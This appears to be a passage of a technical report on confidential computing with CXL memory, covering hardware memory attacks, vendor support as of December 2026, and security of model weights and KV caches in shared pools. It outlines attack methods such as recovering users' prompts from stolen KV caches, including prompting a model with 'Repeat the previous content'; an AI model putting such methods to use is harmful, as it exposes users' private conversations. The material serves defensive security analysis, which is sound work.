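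An operator can get the best available entry in each row by combining IDE with initiator-based encryption. The combination still does not stop the device from replaying old data, and it leaves access patterns visible at the DRAM.

### Whether a sealed CXL module can be safer than a DIMM

A DIMM's bus carries addresses and commands in the clear, and an interposer placed between the DIMM and its socket can read them. A manufacturer of CXL memory could solder the DRAM chips inside a closed module, leaving a link protected by IDE as the only exposed connection. Such a module might resist attacks that work on local memory.

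The table tests this argument against the four attacks on memory modules. The researchers attacked DIMMs, so both columns on the right are inferences.

| Attack | Same approach on a CXL link with IDE | Same approach inside the device |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM: false module size | Fails if IDE also protects CXL.io, which carries the device's settings | Possible if the controller trusts a module's configuration chip |
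| Battering RAM: redirected addresses | Fails, because IDE authenticates addresses | Possible on DDR4 |
| TEE.fail: repeated ciphertext | Fails, because identical data encrypts differently each time | Possible; with IDE alone the attacker reads plaintext |
| DDRop: dropped writes | Fails, because a missing flit invalidates the authentication code | Possible on DDR5 |

The argument holds against an attacker with a cheap interposer and a few minutes at the rack. The attacker could still crash the VM by disturbing the link, but could not read its data or restore old values undetected.

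The advantage disappears if the module is not really closed. Boje's board has ordinary slots for memory modules, and an attacker can install an interposer in an expander's DIMM slots just as in a motherboard's. A plain metal case only delays an attacker who has time to open it. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery among the ways to install an interposer, and an attacker may then have days to do it.

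ShieldCXL, the 2025 research proposal, addresses this weakness with a seal that detects intrusion. The seal would protect against the attacks in the right-hand column of the table, at least once it was installed and powered. ShieldCXL also obscures the traffic on the CXL channel, which probably reduces usable bandwidth because hiding the timing of memory accesses usually means sending extra traffic. The design depends on the CXL chip being trustworthy, so it would not protect a tenant from a device like Boje's.

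A sealed module also leaves the local DIMMs exposed. DDRop defeated TDX by corrupting page tables, and these stay in local memory even if all of a VM's data moves to CXL. An attacker would put the interposer on the local DIMMs instead. The sealed module therefore makes a confidential VM safer only if the processor keeps its page tables and other security structures in protected memory too.

### Toleo: freshness for 28 TB

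Toleo, proposed by Dong and colleagues in 2024, seals only a small part of the memory and uses it to check the rest. The data stays in ordinary DRAM, both local and attached over CXL. A separate 168 GB device holds version numbers for 28 TB of memory, shared by four servers. In this "smart memory", the logic and the DRAM sit in one chip package, with connections so small that opening the package would destroy it. In the threat model, the attacker can control the hypervisor and tamper with the DIMM and CXL channels.

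Each write and read involves the version number:

1. When the processor writes a cache line to memory, Toleo increases the line's version number and returns it over a link protected by IDE.
2. The processor encrypts the line using the version number. It also calculates an authentication code from the version number, the address and the ciphertext.
3. The processor stores the ciphertext and the code in ordinary memory.
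4. When it reads the line back, it gets the current version number from a cache on the chip or from Toleo, and calculates the code again.
5. If the codes differ, the processor destroys the protected data and shuts down.

If DDRop dropped a write, the version number in Toleo would have changed while the old line and its old code stayed in DRAM, so step 5 would detect the attack. The same check would detect an aliasing device that returned a line written under another address. Because the version number changes the encryption, repeated data no longer produces repeated ciphertext, which removes the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. These are inferences from the design, because Toleo predates most of the attacks.

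The standard alternative is a tree of hashes, which for 28 TB could add up to 13 memory accesses to a single read. Toleo doesn't need the tree because it trusts the memory that holds the version numbers. Space is still a problem, because storing a full version number for every line would take far more than 168 GB.

To save space, Dong and colleagues' Toleo stores only the lowest 27 bits of each 64-bit version number and leaves the rest in ordinary memory. Short numbers repeat sooner, so Toleo starts each one at a random value and keeps it secret. An attacker who replays an old line has a 1 in 134 million chance that its number matches, and a single mismatch shuts the processor down.

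The other saving is possible because programs tend to update neighbouring lines equally often. As a result, 92% of the 4 KB pages in the tested programs needed only 12 bytes of version data each. Pages with uneven writes need more.

In simulations of 12 programs, including genome analysis, databases and a language model, freshness protection added about 2% to the running time of a baseline that already included encryption and authentication. The version cache supplied 98% of the version numbers the processor needed, compared with 60–70% for hash trees. Authentication codes and the upper parts of the version numbers take up 3.2 TB of the 28 TB.

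The simulated system uses IDE in skid mode but withholds data from the processor until all the checks are complete, which avoids skid mode's main risk. Dong and colleagues also assume that requests can pass through switches in IDE "selective streams", but the CXL standard defines these streams only for CXL.io, and Toleo sends its requests over CXL.mem. The design would still work with the direct link to each server that the paper describes.

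Toleo would require large changes to existing hardware. Processors would need new caches and checking logic, and all four servers would depend on one trusted device. Toleo does not hide access patterns in ordinary memory. The shutdown rule also lets an attacker with an interposer easily stop a server by altering a single bit. That risk is reasonable for a tenant who fears silent corruption more than an outage, and Toleo defends against DDRop more completely than a sealed expander does.

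## 2024–2026: support in processors, memory controllers and operating systems

As of December 2026, the only documented way to run a confidential VM on CXL memory is to use an AMD EPYC server, whose processor encrypts the data before it reaches the memory device. This method does not use TSP. Three years after the CXL Consortium published TSP, no processor maker, memory maker or cloud provider appears to have announced a product that supports it. Cloud customers can use TSP only if the processor, memory device and boot firmware all support it and a provider offers the combination.

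### AMD encrypts in the processor

In a 2023 white paper on its EPYC 9004 processors, AMD promised that confidential VMs would have the same protection for CXL memory as for local DDR5, whichever company made the expander. The processor must therefore be encrypting the data itself (initiator-based encryption), because AMD cannot count on every expander to do it. AMD's table of security features by processor generation supports this inference, listing encryption of CXL memory as new in the 8004 and 9004 series, along with 256-bit AES-XTS and 1,006 keys. Later series presumably keep the feature, though the server maker or cloud provider has to switch it on.

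The same table lists up to 63 "multi host keys" without explaining them. The name suggests that several hosts share these keys, as encrypted shared memory would require.

AMD could do this without TSP because the processor already checks SEV-SNP's page-ownership table. The expander only has to store and return ciphertext.

CXL memory is nevertheless more vulnerable than local memory to replay attacks by the hypervisor. Without TSP's lock, the hypervisor could reprogram the expander's decoder to map one of its own pages to the confidential VM's data. It could then copy the VM's ciphertext and write it back later, making the VM read an old value.

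AMD may have another defence. Its *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists an alias check, added in response to the BadRAM attack, but it is unclear whether the check covers memory behind a CXL port or runs again after start-up. Nobody has demonstrated the decoder attack on an EPYC server. An operator who wants to rule out the attack should ask AMD what stops the hypervisor from changing the decoders while a confidential VM is running.

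AMD's approach also does without authentication of the memory device, so a dishonest expander could still corrupt or replay data.

### A policy bit that lets tenants refuse CXL

The owner of an SEV-SNP guest supplies a policy at launch. Nobody can change the policy afterwards, and the guest's attestation report includes it. In September 2023, AMD added a policy bit called CXL_ALLOW. Unless the bit is 1, the firmware refuses to launch the guest on a machine that contains any CXL memory or devices.

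This gives AMD's tenants a choice that TSP does not offer, but they can only allow or forbid CXL memory as a whole. A hospital that trusts only local DRAM can set the bit to 0, but it cannot use the policy to accept only expanders from a particular manufacturer with an encrypted link. A 1 in the attestation report also does not show whether the machine has any CXL memory, or whether the guest's own pages are on it.

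A tenant who relies on setting the bit to 0 also has to require recent firmware, because older versions would launch the guest on a machine with an expander anyway. The policy has fields for the lowest acceptable version of the firmware interface, so the tenant can require at least 1.55, the version that introduced the bit. Even then, the tenant should confirm that the processor's firmware reports the feature, because firmware without it doesn't make the check. The specification describes the check as part of the launch, which leaves open what happens if the operator adds an expander later.

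Linux support took two more years. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, has a list of the policy bits that a guest may set, and CXL_ALLOW was missing from it. In October 2025 an AMD engineer proposed adding it (Lendacky, 2025, *KVM*), and a KVM maintainer has since committed the patch.

On a server with an expander and firmware that enforces the policy, a guest with the bit set to 0 could not launch, and unmodified KVM rejected a guest with the bit set to 1. The server therefore could not run any SEV-SNP guests, even those that would have used only local memory. Cloud providers that maintain their own hypervisors could have fixed this earlier, but everyone else had to wait for the patch, which came two years after AMD advertised the capability in its white paper.

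### Intel TDX waits for TSP

Boje's statement that TDX did not support CXL memory relied on a 2023 Intel document, but later evidence supports it. In October 2024, Intel engineer Williams explained in *tdx, memory hotplug* that TDX requires memory with both encryption and integrity. CXL memory could not join the trusted computing base until processors and expanders with TSP arrived, which Williams expected with "future generation hardware". Until then, operators were not expected to install CXL memory in servers that would run TDX.

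Intel does not appear to have announced such hardware since. In its April 2026 paper on memory protection, Intel warns that not all of its chips support these protections for all types of memory. The paper does not mention CXL, so it is unclear whether a newer Xeon has lifted the restriction. It is safer for buyers to assume that TDX cannot use CXL memory unless Intel confirms otherwise for a specific processor.

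Intel needs TSP and AMD does not, probably because the two companies keep their ownership records in different places. AMD uses a table that is separate from the data and has an entry for each page. TDX marks every 64-byte line, and according to Intel, some processors store that mark in the memory's error-correction bits, while others use a separate table in memory. On an expander, the device manages the error correction, so the processor cannot put its mark there. TSP's TE State would give Intel an equivalent mark that the device keeps. Intel could presumably use a separate table for CXL memory instead, but Williams's account suggests that it chose to wait for TSP.

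### What happens to an expander on a TDX server

Linux applies the restriction to the whole machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, as it stood in June 2026, the kernel keeps memory that TDX cannot use out of its general supply, so that any page it allocates is suitable for a confidential VM. When TDX starts, the kernel passes the TDX module a list of usable regions, which then stays fixed. If an operator adds incompatible memory later, the kernel refuses to bring it into use.

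The kernel cannot give the expander's memory to ordinary programs and VMs on the server in the usual way either. They can still reach it directly through Device DAX. Williams called this a hack to avoid wasting the memory completely. Confidential VMs cannot use the memory this way, because Linux allocates their memory only from the general supply.

The refusal was also hard to diagnose. An operator who tried to switch on an expander got the message "Operation not permitted", with no mention of TDX. Huang Ying, then at Intel, proposed one clear message for the whole memory range. Printing from the existing check would have produced a message for every 128 MB block, or 512 messages for a 64 GB expander.

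While reviewing that patch, Williams (2024) found a larger gap, described in *x86, tdx, memory hotplug*. The kernel checked memory that arrived after start-up but assumed that all memory present at start-up was compatible, so CXL memory that the boot firmware had already set up as ordinary memory would pass unchecked. Williams withdrew an earlier approval of the patch and proposed first rejecting incompatible memory at start-up, then telling the kernel which ranges are compatible, and only then handling memory that arrives later. According to the 2026 documentation, the kernel builds its list from the regions that TDX reports as compatible, so at least the intended behaviour seems clear. An operator with an expander should still check the TDX messages in the kernel log after start-up.

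TSP would not remove every obstacle to pooling on TDX. Williams described how dynamic capacity could work. The boot firmware admits the expander and reserves a fixed range of addresses for it, and memory can then be added in that range while the server runs. Removing memory is harder because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, TDX assumes that compatible memory stays physically present while the machine runs, and the firmware should never allow its removal. A pool that moves memory between hosts must both add and remove it, so Intel would have to relax this assumption.

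TDX also needs memory for its own records, equal to about 1/256 of the memory it protects. A 1 TB expander would require about 4 GB of memory that TDX already trusts, most likely the server's local DRAM.

### Intel's plans

In October 2026 Intel announced that its forthcoming Xeon generation, Diamond Rapids, would be the last to support SGX, its older technology for protecting parts of applications. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX and add trusted I/O, better attestation and post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The article gives no dates for these additions.

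The article suggests that trusted I/O might cover CXL expanders, though it says Intel has not confirmed this. The suggestion is doubtful because Intel's trusted I/O feature, TDX Connect, relies on TDISP, which does not suit memory expanders. Support for expanders would more likely arrive as a separate TSP feature.

### Arm and the designs that chip makers can license

There is even less public information about Arm. Many companies can build the Arm CCA architecture into their own processors, so each has to decide whether its confidential VMs may use CXL memory. None appears to have announced that it allows this.

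The nearest thing to evidence of support is a CXL 4.0 link encryption design that Synopsys sells to chip makers to build into their own products. Synopsys lists support for Arm CCA, TDISP on CXL.io, and TSP on CXL.cache and CXL.mem. The design supports containment and skid modes on links of 2 to 16 lanes.

A link-encryption block with TSP support presumably carries TSP's additional request types correctly and works with its security states, but the chip maker still has to build the logic that stores the TE State, checks requests, encrypts the DRAM and answers the host's configuration messages. A company that licenses the Synopsys design could therefore sell a memory controller that encrypts the link but does not support TSP.

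Verification tools, which chip designers use to test a simulated chip before paying to manufacture it, are another hint of what is coming. Arora reported in August 2025 that Siemens' tools for CXL had more than 2,000 checklist items, over 500 of them for the full security stack, and more than 300 ready-made security tests. Engineers can run the tests with every security layer active or configure the layers separately, which helps them locate a fault.

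Siemens probably maintains this test suite because it has customers who are designing TSP hardware or planning to. It is unclear from the tools who those customers are, or whether they are making processors, accelerators or memory devices.

### Memory controllers

Product descriptions often use "encryption" or "security" for several different things. A controller may encrypt the link, the stored data, both or neither, and even encrypting both is not enough to implement TSP.

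Most expanders on sale cannot use TSP because of their CXL version. Natu's February 2025 presentation described the devices on the market as CXL 1.1 and 2.0, and the 68-byte flits of those versions rule out TSP. The Micron and Astera Labs expanders that AMD cites in its white paper date from 2022, before TSP existed.

Marvell's Structera A 2504 controller, a CXL 2.0 device, encrypts its DRAM with AES-XTS and 256-bit keys, according to StorageReview's *Marvell Extends CXL Ecosystem Leadership with Structera Interoperability*. This encryption protects data on stolen memory modules but does not replace TSP's access checks.

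In October 2026 Marvell announced two successors, the Structera X 3406 and 3506. According to ServerNews, they support CXL 3.2, encrypt the link and encrypt memory with AES-256. They also include Caliptra 2.0, a standard security block that checks whether a chip and its firmware are genuine. Marvell calls them the first CXL memory-expansion controllers with post-quantum protection. Engineering samples are due in the first quarter of 2027.

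The ServerNews report does not mention TSP, which is optional in CXL 3.2. Marvell's controllers have most of the features TSP needs: large flits, link encryption, memory encryption and a way to prove their identity. Marvell could plausibly add TSP or may already have done so.

| Product | Link encryption | Encryption of stored data | TSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell Structera A 2504 (CXL 2.0) | Unclear | Yes, AES-XTS 256 | Ruled out by its CXL version |
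| Marvell Structera X 3406 and 3506 (CXL 3.2) | Announced | Announced, AES-256 | Not stated |
| Synopsys CXL 4.0 link-encryption design | Yes | Outside its function | Lists support, but supplies only part of what a device needs |

The lack of TSP matters more when memory is pooled. Marvell's first Structera X controllers, launched in July 2024, could each serve two processors. The new ones can serve four hosts, with up to 9 TB of DDR4 on the 3406 or 6 TB of DDR5 on the 3506. TSP permits this multi-headed arrangement, but without TSP the hosts have no standard way to stop a hypervisor from accessing a confidential VM's memory lines, and they depend on their processors to encrypt everything.

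One of the new controllers' main attractions is compression, which does not work on data the processor has already encrypted. The controllers compress data at up to 250 GB/s, and Marvell claims this increases effective capacity two- to threefold, according to ServerNews. If a confidential VM on an EPYC server stored its data on a Structera X 3506 with 6 TB of DRAM, it would have an effective capacity of 6 TB, while an ordinary VM might have 12 to 18 TB.

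A tenant who wants both confidentiality and compression needs the controller to encrypt data and check access, as TSP does. Compression therefore gives Marvell a commercial reason to support TSP that makers of plain expanders lack.

Both models also have slots for ordinary memory modules (18 in the DDR4 version and 12 in the DDR5 version), so the argument for a sealed CXL module does not apply to them.

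### Boot firmware and Linux

Under TSP, software that runs before the operating system admits memory. For this reason, a kernel developer concluded in the mailing-list thread *PCI/IDE* that Linux does not currently need to manage link encryption for CXL.

This makes the operating system's part fairly easy and leaves most of the work to firmware. According to Williams, a firmware component called "mcheck" lists the address ranges TDX may use on Intel servers. To support TSP, Intel's firmware would have to authenticate the expander, check its capabilities, lock it and add its addresses to that list. Server makers would then have to ship the firmware and keep it up to date. Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced firmware that does this.

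### Testing and certification

The CXL Consortium added TSP tests to the standard with CXL 3.2 in December 2024. It holds several test events a year and keeps a public list of devices that have passed. Natu counted more than 48 devices on the list in February 2025, but official testing for CXL 2.0 had started only two months earlier, so being listed was not evidence that a device supported TSP.

Official testing for CXL 2.0 began about four years after the specification came out in November 2020. If CXL 3.1, the first version with TSP, takes as long, its testing would start around the end of 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on one earlier case, and the consortium may move faster now that it has the tests. Even so, early buyers of TSP hardware will probably have to rely on the vendors' own results.

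The lack of certification matters more for TSP than for most CXL features. A fault in ordinary memory expansion usually causes noticeable errors, but normal programs would run correctly on a device that skips a TSP access check, so only a deliberate test would expose the fault.

### Cloud services

No cloud provider appears to advertise confidential VMs that use CXL memory. Tom's Hardware lists Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Volcano Cloud among the providers that offer TDX, and reports that Red Hat, Canonical and VMware are adding TDX support to their software. Based on the TDX evidence above, the providers' TDX VMs run on local memory.

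AMD's processors would allow a provider to offer such a service, even without advertising it. If CXL_ALLOW is 0 in the attestation report and the firmware enforces the bit, the machine had no CXL memory when the VM started. If it is 1, the customer has to ask the provider whether the machine had any.

A customer who sets the bit to 0 cannot use a server with an expander, even if the provider promises to keep the VM in local memory. To serve such customers, a provider needs some servers without CXL, much as a provider that offers TDX has to keep CXL memory out of its TDX servers. Both restrictions reduce the savings from pooling, because the provider can no longer move every VM to any server with room.

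### Status in December 2026

In the table, "shipping" means that customers can obtain the hardware, "announced" means that a vendor has promised it, and "not stated" means that we found no clear public commitment. The dates refer to the latest evidence.

| Part of the chain | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 8004 and 9004: encryption of CXL memory for confidential VMs | Shipping | AMD, since 2023 |
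| AMD processors: TSP | Not stated | – |
| Intel TDX on CXL memory | Unavailable in 2024; no change stated since | Williams, October 2024; Intel, April 2026 |
| Intel processors: TSP | Not stated; expected on future hardware | Williams, October 2024 |
| Arm CCA on CXL memory | Not stated | – |
| CXL 2.0 controllers that encrypt stored data | Shipping | ServerNews, October 2026 |
| CXL 3.2 controllers with link and memory encryption | Announced; samples in early 2027 | ServerNews, October 2026 |
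| Memory devices with full TSP | Not stated | – |
| Boot firmware that admits TSP devices | Not stated | – |
| KVM support for AMD's CXL_ALLOW bit | Committed to the code | Lendacky, October 2025 |
| TSP compliance tests | Published | CXL Consortium, December 2024 |
| Official certification of TSP devices | Not stated | Natu, February 2025 |
| Cloud service with confidential VMs on CXL memory | Not stated | – |

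An operator who needs this combination now should use EPYC servers with directly attached expanders, and confirm that the firmware and hypervisor handle the CXL_ALLOW bit. Buying a CXL 3.2 controller in the hope of adding TSP later is risky unless the vendor commits in writing to supporting it. The controller may lack the necessary hardware, and the host processor must also support TSP.

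## 2025–2026: model weights and KV caches in CXL memory

Running a language model requires memory for its weights and its KV cache. The weights are the numbers set in training, and they are the same for every user. The KV cache stores the keys and values that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word) in one conversation, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again before it writes the next token. The GPU can read both fastest from its own memory, but that memory is small and expensive, and the KV cache grows with each token.

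### How large a KV cache gets

The size of a KV cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and normally uses 2 bytes per number. One token therefore takes 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, and a conversation of 131,072 tokens takes 40 GiB. *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 MB for 128 tokens of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which matches the formula.

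The weights of the 70B model take about 140 GB. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, so the weights and a single full-length conversation would fill the GPU's memory.

When the GPU runs out of room, the server can either discard a cache and recompute it later or move it somewhere else. Discarding AI agents' caches leads to a lot of recomputation. Jang and colleagues cite traces in which an agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns, builds up as many as a million tokens, and reuses more than 95% of them from one turn to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax* (2026) reports a finding from the SC26 supercomputing conference that an agent's session typically resumes after about two minutes, once its tools have finished. By then, a 160 GiB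 cache that favours recent data has kept only 1% of the session's context.

Newer models need less memory per token. Vikram Sharma Mailthody of Nvidia Research said at SC26 that the requirement halves every year, and that the memory needed for a 128,000-token context has fallen from about 64 GB to less than 1 GB in three years. Halving every year would give only an eightfold reduction in that time, so the figure of less than 1 GB must describe the most memory-efficient models. Mailthody still expects total demand to rise, because contexts are growing towards millions of tokens.

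CXL lets a server add memory beyond its own slots, reuse old DDR4 modules, and share a pool of memory with other servers. DRAM remains expensive, however. Jang and colleagues price 15.36 TB of DDR5 modules at about $782,000, compared with $13,600 for the same capacity in fast flash storage.

Weights are less suited to CXL memory than KV caches. A dense 70B model reads all 140 GB of its weights at every step, which takes more than two seconds over a 64 GB/s link. CXL memory makes more sense for idle models, or for parts of a model that are used for few tokens. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) applies it to Engram, a large table of learned values from which the model looks up a few entries for each token.

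### Measurements and demonstrations

The largest reported gains come from Alibaba Cloud. *Beluga* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial CXL 2.0 switch that connects up to 16 servers to 8 TB of memory, and compared it with a pool reached by RDMA, in which a network card reads and writes another server's memory directly. With CXL, the time to the first token fell by 89.6% and throughput rose 7.35-fold, though another comparison in the paper puts the throughput gain at up to 4.79-fold. Much of the delay in RDMA comes from coordination. In a 16 KB transfer that took 10.55 microseconds, moving the data took 2.68 microseconds.

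Jang and colleagues, most of whom work for the memory maker SK hynix, built a cheaper pool from prototype devices that put a small amount of DRAM in front of flash storage. The serving software specifies which parts of a cache it will need, and the device copies them from flash to DRAM in advance. With equal amounts of DRAM, the pool performed 3.0 times as well as LMCache, a program that keeps KV caches in the server's own memory. The advantage shrank to 1.45 times when separate servers processed the prompts and generated the answers. The prototype performed about 30% worse than a 1 TB pool made only of DRAM, but used a sixteenth as much DRAM.

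Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington and Intel tested the weak point of such pools, which is that current hardware does not keep shared data consistent between servers. Software has to do it with locks and by flushing caches. Tom's Hardware reports the results for four servers on one CXL memory box:

| Workload | One server | Four servers |
|---|---|---|
| Graph search | 0.55 s | 0.74 s |
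| Triangle counting in a graph | 2.43 s | 0.97 s |
| Hash table, 95% reads | 4.1 million operations/s | 16.6 million operations/s |

The graph search slowed down mainly because the servers had to flush shared data repeatedly. Acquiring a free lock took a median of 3.7 microseconds. When several servers tried to acquire the same lock, one attempt in twenty took 132 microseconds or more.

The tests did not include KV caches, but these should behave more like the hash table, because one server writes a block and others only read it. A block of 128 tokens from the 70B model is 40 MiB and takes about 650 microseconds to cross a 64 GB/s link, so acquiring a lock that no other server holds adds less than 1% to the transfer time.

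Vendors have demonstrated more systems than they have published measurements for. In October 2026 the chip company XCENA and SK hynix demonstrated several inference servers sharing a KV cache through a CXL pool. The Korea Times' *XCENA showcases CXL memory solution for SK hynix at OCP Global Summit* (2026) gives no performance figures and reports that the companies are still testing the technology in real inference environments. At SC26, SK hynix claimed that its own design, part of which it called a research prototype, improved time to first token 2.6-fold over RDMA. Micron claimed that a reference design produced gains of 10 to 30 times for agents.

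Commercial services already move KV caches out of GPU memory, but the established systems store them on media other than CXL memory. Jang and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which keeps reusable context on disk for its API customers. The published evidence for shared CXL pools consists of research systems, prototypes and demonstrations. XCENA's chief executive, who has an incentive to be optimistic, told Blocks & Files that "we're still early". Operators therefore still have time to settle the security design before installing the hardware.

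### What an attacker gains from weights and from caches

Weights are the developer's main asset. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying and can retrain it to drop its refusals. The developer cannot undo the theft by changing a key. Published weights need no secrecy but still need integrity protection, since an attacker who alters them could change the answers that every user gets. An attacker gains little by replaying old data, because weights do not change while a model is in service.

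A KV cache exposes the users. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, attacked the caches of seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 real conversations. They recovered text from six of them. The attack on the seventh, for which they used a different model's weights, failed. Their attacker can read the stored cache and normally has a copy of the model or of the base model behind it. The most effective attack works by guessing:

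1. The attacker runs the model on the part of the prompt recovered so far and ranks the possible next tokens by likelihood.
2. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the cache entry that it would produce.
3. The correct token's entry lies much closer to the stolen one than the others do, so the attacker accepts it and moves on to the next position.

The table shows the similarity between the original and recovered text, where 1 is a perfect match. The attacker first fed the model known text to learn how its cache entries vary.

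| Weights the attacker has | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model (five models) | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| The base model of a fine-tuned target | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| A different model | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

This attack needs only one layer of the cache, which is 512 MiB in the 40 GiB example, so a system that leaves even a small part of a cache unprotected can leak the whole prompt. A cruder attack loads the full stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". It recovered the gist of many prompts, with an average similarity of 0.58.

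The guessing attack fails with a different model, so an operator who hosts somebody else's secret model in a confidential VM and captures only the cache lacks the weights to carry it out. Anyone can obtain the weights of an open model, so its caches need encryption more urgently than its weights do.

Encryption does not stop leaks through the serving software. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attackers who send a guessed prompt as ordinary customers and measure the response time. A fast answer suggests that another user's cache contained the same text. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical because servers reuse caches in blocks of about 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block at once. Their objection holds for free text but not for a standard letter in which only a name or a diagnosis is unknown. The simple defence is to reuse caches only within one user's session, but according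 to *CachePrune* this drastically reduces the benefit of reuse. Agents should lose less of that benefit than chatbots, because much of what they reuse comes from their own earlier turns.

Tampering is also harder to notice than in most programs. Micron found that when a server reads stale cache data from a pool, the model keeps running but returns wrong tokens for some requests. A malicious memory device that replayed old blocks could cause the same errors.

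### From the GPU to the CXL device

Under today's confidential computing, a KV cache takes the following route out of an Nvidia GPU:

1. In GPU memory, the cache is plaintext. Access rules keep the hypervisor out, but, as *CloakLM* (2026) notes, the GPU does not encrypt the memory itself.
2. The GPU encrypts the data with AES-GCM and sends it over PCIe to a buffer in ordinary host memory. It cannot write to the VM's private memory, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).
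3. The GPU driver in the confidential VM decrypts the data into private memory.
4. The processor encrypts each line again when it leaves for local DRAM.
5. The serving software copies the cache to CXL memory.

Protection holds through step 4 and continues at step 5 only if the processor also encrypts CXL traffic, as AMD's EPYC does, or the device supports TSP. Otherwise, the memory device and any switch on the way receive plaintext. Luo and colleagues report that operators of confidential AI services often deliberately place KV caches outside the protected environment to gain speed.

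The fast systems described above avoid most of this route. In Beluga, the GPU reads and writes the pool directly. According to *SAC* (2026), another system, TraCT, does the same by pinning the shared CXL memory so that the GPU can treat it as a fixed host buffer. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential VMs on their Intel and Nvidia test system do not support pinned buffers, and that GPUs in confidential mode cannot use RDMA directly. Beluga's speed-up therefore cannot be used to predict the performance of confidential inference.

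Confidential computing reduces throughput only slightly while the data stays on the GPU. NVIDIA measured a loss of 1.0–7.5% on its B300 GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 1.5–3% on B200s with well-chosen settings. Transfers between processor and GPU slow down much more. In two of Asad and Grunseid's tests, encrypted traffic ran at about 10 GB/s and 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s unencrypted. One processor core handles the encryption for each GPU, and extra threads do not help. Asad and Grunseid therefore advise against moving KV caches off the GPU in confidential mode.

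The advice to stay on the GPU seems too strict for long conversations. Recomputing a 131,072-token cache for a 70B model takes at least 2 × 70 billion × 131,072 operations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. At 550 trillion operations per second, the rate in Asad and Grunseid's confidential training test, one GPU would need 33 seconds. Loading the 40 GiB cache instead takes 4.3 seconds at 10 GB/s and 12.3 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. For short prompts, the difference is too small to matter much, and the advice is sound.

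TDISP should eventually let a GPU write directly to a confidential VM's private memory. Asad and Grunseid expect this to remove the intermediate buffer, but their system did not yet support it.

### One cache for several servers

Much of the value of a pool comes from sharing. If a user's next message goes to a different server, that server can read the cache from the pool instead of recomputing it. Some operators also use one group of servers to process prompts and another to generate the answers, so every cache has to move between them. TSP does not cover simultaneous sharing or switches, so it does not protect the arrangement operators find most attractive.

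Encryption in the processor does not work for memory shared between servers, because servers with separate keys cannot read each other's blocks. Goswami and colleagues add that commercial designs such as TDX and SEV do not let protected environments share memory even on a single machine.

However, a KV cache is easier to share safely than ordinary memory. Programs change ordinary memory a few bytes at a time and rely on the hardware to protect every cache line. A serving program handles a KV cache in blocks of many megabytes and writes each block only once. It can therefore encrypt the blocks itself before they leave the confidential VM and treat the pool as untrusted storage.

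### What software encryption would cost

Asad and Grunseid measured AES-256-GCM at 13.9 GB/s on one processor core. Separate cores can process separate blocks, so five cores could in principle keep up with a 64 GB/s CXL link. The table applies the published rates to the 40 GiB cache.

| Step | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the pool over one CXL link | 64 GB/s | 0.7 s |
| Decrypt on one core | 13.9 GB/s | 3.1 s |
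| Decrypt on five cores | 69.5 GB/s | 0.6 s |
| Send to the GPU, ordinary mode | 51.6 GB/s | 0.8 s |
| Send to the GPU, confidential mode | 3.5–10 GB/s | 4.3–12.3 s |
| Recompute on one GPU instead | – | At least 33 s |

The transfer to the GPU takes most of the time. If the server decrypts one block while it sends the previous one, software encryption adds almost no time, though it occupies processor cores. These estimates come from separate measurements, and competition for memory bandwidth would make a real system slower.

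Luo and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling the delay of standard encryption prohibitive, and *Here is a GIFT* (2026) also describes the overhead as significant. Their concern is reasonable for an ordinary server, where decrypting on one core would take nearly four times as long as the transfer to the GPU. In a confidential VM, however, the transfer is already slow, so the added decryption time matters much less.

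Luo and colleagues propose a lighter method, KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block with secret matrices and a random reordering. It usually added less than 1% to latency and stopped the attacks they had developed. But it does not detect tampering, and cryptographers have studied it far less than AES. AES-GCM is the safer choice where five spare cores are available.

Software encryption also solves the replay problem with little local memory. AES-GCM produces a 16-byte authentication code for each block and needs a 12-byte starting value. The 40 GiB cache consists of 1,024 blocks, so the VM can keep all the codes and starting values in 28 KiB of local memory. If the pool returns an old block, it does not match the stored code. General memory needs something like Toleo because it has billions of small lines that change constantly.

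Servers that share a pool need a common way to find blocks. Micron's system names each block after its content. A confidential version could include that name and the model's version in the authenticated data, so that a server could detect when it received a different block from the one it requested. The name should come from a keyed hash, because with an unkeyed one the pool's operator could test guesses about a prompt by hashing them. The servers must also never encrypt two blocks with the same key and initialization vector, which is easiest to ensure if each server writes with its own key.

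Even with software encryption, the operator can still see which server reads which block, and when. The number of blocks reveals roughly how long a conversation is. XCENA's feature for searching inside the memory device would also not work on encrypted blocks.

### Salus and GPUs with their own CXL memory

A GPU that extended its own memory with CXL memory would need hardware protection, since it would constantly fetch small pieces of data. In 2024, Abdullah, Lee, Zhou and Awad presented Salus, which addresses this case. The survey *Next-Gen Computing Systems with Compute Express Link* (2024) describes Salus as a new security model for unified memory shared by different kinds of accelerators.

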